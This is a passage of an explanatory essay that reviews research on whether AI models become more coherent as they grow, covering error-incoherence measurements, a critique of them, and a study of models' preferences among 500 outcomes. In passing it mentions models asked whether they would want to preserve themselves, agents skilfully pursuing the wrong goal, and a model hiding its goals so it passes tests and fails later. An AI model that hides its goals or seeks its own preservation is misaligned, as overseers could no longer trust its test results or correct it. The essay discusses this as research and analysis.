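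The survey's wording may explain much of the result. A thermostat fits "a single fixed utility function" very well because its behaviour is simple. Google is harder to describe this way, but that could be because it pursues many things, not because it pursues them inconsistently. The question about self-undermining behaviour is closer to the usual meaning of coherence. Because the survey combined the three questions, a low rank could mean that an entity was inconsistent or just that its goals were complicated. The survey might therefore be better evidence that people think more intelligent entities have more complicated goals, as the ranking of the paramecium, the dog and the human roughly suggests.

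The limits of what we understand and observe could also affect the rankings. Sohl-Dickstein mentions that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, but seem less so because we understand fewer of its actions. And a simple creature may seem coherent only because we usually see it in the surroundings it suits. An oak tree's behaviour is easy to summarise, but as one commenter pointed out, a thirsty oak in a box won't pull a lever to get water.

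The organisations are also a biased sample, because people mostly hear about those that are unusually clever or unusually well run. Suppose intelligence and coherence were unrelated and organisations were evenly divided among the four combinations of high and low. If nobody listed the quarter that were low in both, the rest would show a correlation of −0.5. The same arithmetic gave a correlation of 0.5 for the 400 possible agents.

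### Asking the same question thirty times

Sohl-Dickstein later worked on a test that doesn't rely on opinions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same problem many times, usually at least 30, and measured how much of their error was consistent. They used a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the difference between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. In the table's example, each model answers the same question twice. The correct answer is 10, and the total error is the average squared distance from 10.

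| Answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 and 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 and 14 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9.9 and 10.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a version of the formula based on probabilities. For programming tasks, they recorded which automated tests each attempt passed and compared the results with a perfect attempt.

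The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included answering difficult science and general knowledge questions, repairing real software, and answering questions such as whether the model would want to preserve itself. These models date from 2025 or earlier and are far less capable than the best current systems, so the results may not hold for newer models.

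The most consistent finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. This could be partly because models reason longer about harder questions. But when the researchers compared attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

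When the researchers raised the limit on reasoning, however, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. They suspect that a higher limit gives models more chance to notice and correct their mistakes.

Averaging several answers also reduced error-incoherence. In theory, averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. In the third row of the table, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 4 to 1, so error-incoherence would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. The researchers found this pattern when they combined up to 32 of o4-mini's answers. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and average several attempts.

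The effect of model size was less clear. On easy general knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias shrank faster than their variance.

Hägele and colleagues found a clearer trend in an artificial task. They trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. As the models got larger, they got closer to the lowest point, and again their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this to mean that, as models grow, they learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably.

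### What does error-incoherence measure?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. A model that is almost always right can count as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, as with the model in the last row of the table.

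Randomness can even be the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can't predict the opponent does best to choose randomly, with equal odds for each move, because an opponent could exploit any pattern. A commenter noted that a measure based on variance would classify such a player as incoherent, however well it played.

The critique also argues that the original paper gave too much weight to cases where larger models were less coherent. In a test of Gemma 3, another family of models, error-incoherence fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The results from the artificial task are also ambiguous, because small models had more bias partly from getting stuck, which reflects a lack of ability and doesn't show that they were pursuing the wrong objective.

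One of the study's authors replied that "coherence" was a confusing name and "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated the results' implications for AI safety, and promised revisions. A version of the blog summary by Hägele and colleagues now uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

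The measure may still be informative about some kinds of failure. A commenter who defended the study pointed out that a skilled agent with the wrong goal should usually fail in the same way each time. The agents that ran past the coin to the end of the level are an example. If a model's failures are scattered, that is some evidence that it isn't skillfully pursuing the wrong goal. The evidence is weak, though, because a model that was hiding its goals might answer every test question correctly and fail only later.

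Neither the study nor its critics measured how simple the models' goals were. High variance can come from a lack of skill rather than complicated goals. For example, an unskilled archer whose only goal is to hit the centre of a target can still scatter arrows all over it.

### Preferences among 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reached a more favourable conclusion about larger models, but they studied preferences instead of errors. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

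To summarise the answers, they gave each outcome an average value μ and a variance σ², which allows for some randomness. The predicted probability that a model will choose outcome x over outcome y is:

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ, the standard normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. If x is worth 1 unit more than y and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 percent of the time. If no set of values predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are not very consistent.

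The models that scored higher on a general knowledge test tended to have more definite preferences, and a single set of values predicted their choices better. They also had fewer cycles, like the one with tea, coffee and juice. If a model decided every pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. For the largest models, less than 1 percent did.

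Larger models were also more consistent about gambles. The value they placed on a gamble, such as a 50 percent chance of 100 dollars, was closer to the average value of its possible results. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option they valued most in just over 60 percent of cases, so their stated preferences often did not predict even their answers to other questions.

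Models that rarely contradict themselves could still have extremely complicated goals. Specifying an arbitrary order for 500 outcomes takes almost 3,800 bits, because there are 500 × 499 × … × 1 possible orders, while "prefer the outcome with more paperclips" takes only a few words. Neither rule would produce cycles. Consistency also doesn't require much intelligence, since the small maze agents that Brown and Young trained had fairly consistent preferences.

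Whether the answers reveal goals is also debatable. Mazeika and colleagues could predict the values from the models' internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. They conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. But a model that had only learned which outcomes people tend to prefer might show the same pattern. The preferences of larger models also resembled each other more closely, which the researchers suspect is because the models learned from much of the same text. A model's stated preferences may have little influence on what it does when it repairs software.

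Such answers can also depend on how researchers ask. Mazeika and colleagues required a choice between A and B, so a model couldn't say directly that it didn't care. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested language models' cultural preferences and found that they were unstable across question formats. They studied different preferences, so their finding doesn't refute the result about 500 outcomes, but it is a reason to repeat Mazeika and colleagues' experiment with other formats.

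The findings of Mazeika and colleagues are compatible with those of Hägele and colleagues. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between two short descriptions, which is a quick task, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models made less random errors on easy questions. Mazeika and colleagues also combined repeated answers, which hides some of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model that picks the parrot in 60 percent of attempts can have a stable average preference even though it gives the other answer 40 percent of the time. A larger model could therefore have more consistent preferences overall and still act unpredictably during a long task.

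To find out whether goals become simpler, researchers would have to measure how briefly they can describe a model's preferences. They could label each of the 500 outcomes with features such as lives saved, money gained or harm to animals, then count how many features they need to predict 90 percent of a model's choices. If they needed fewer features for larger models, that would support Ngo's argument. If they needed more, that would support the commenters who expect goals to grow more complicated. They would have to use the same list of features for every model, or better concepts could again make the same goal look simpler.
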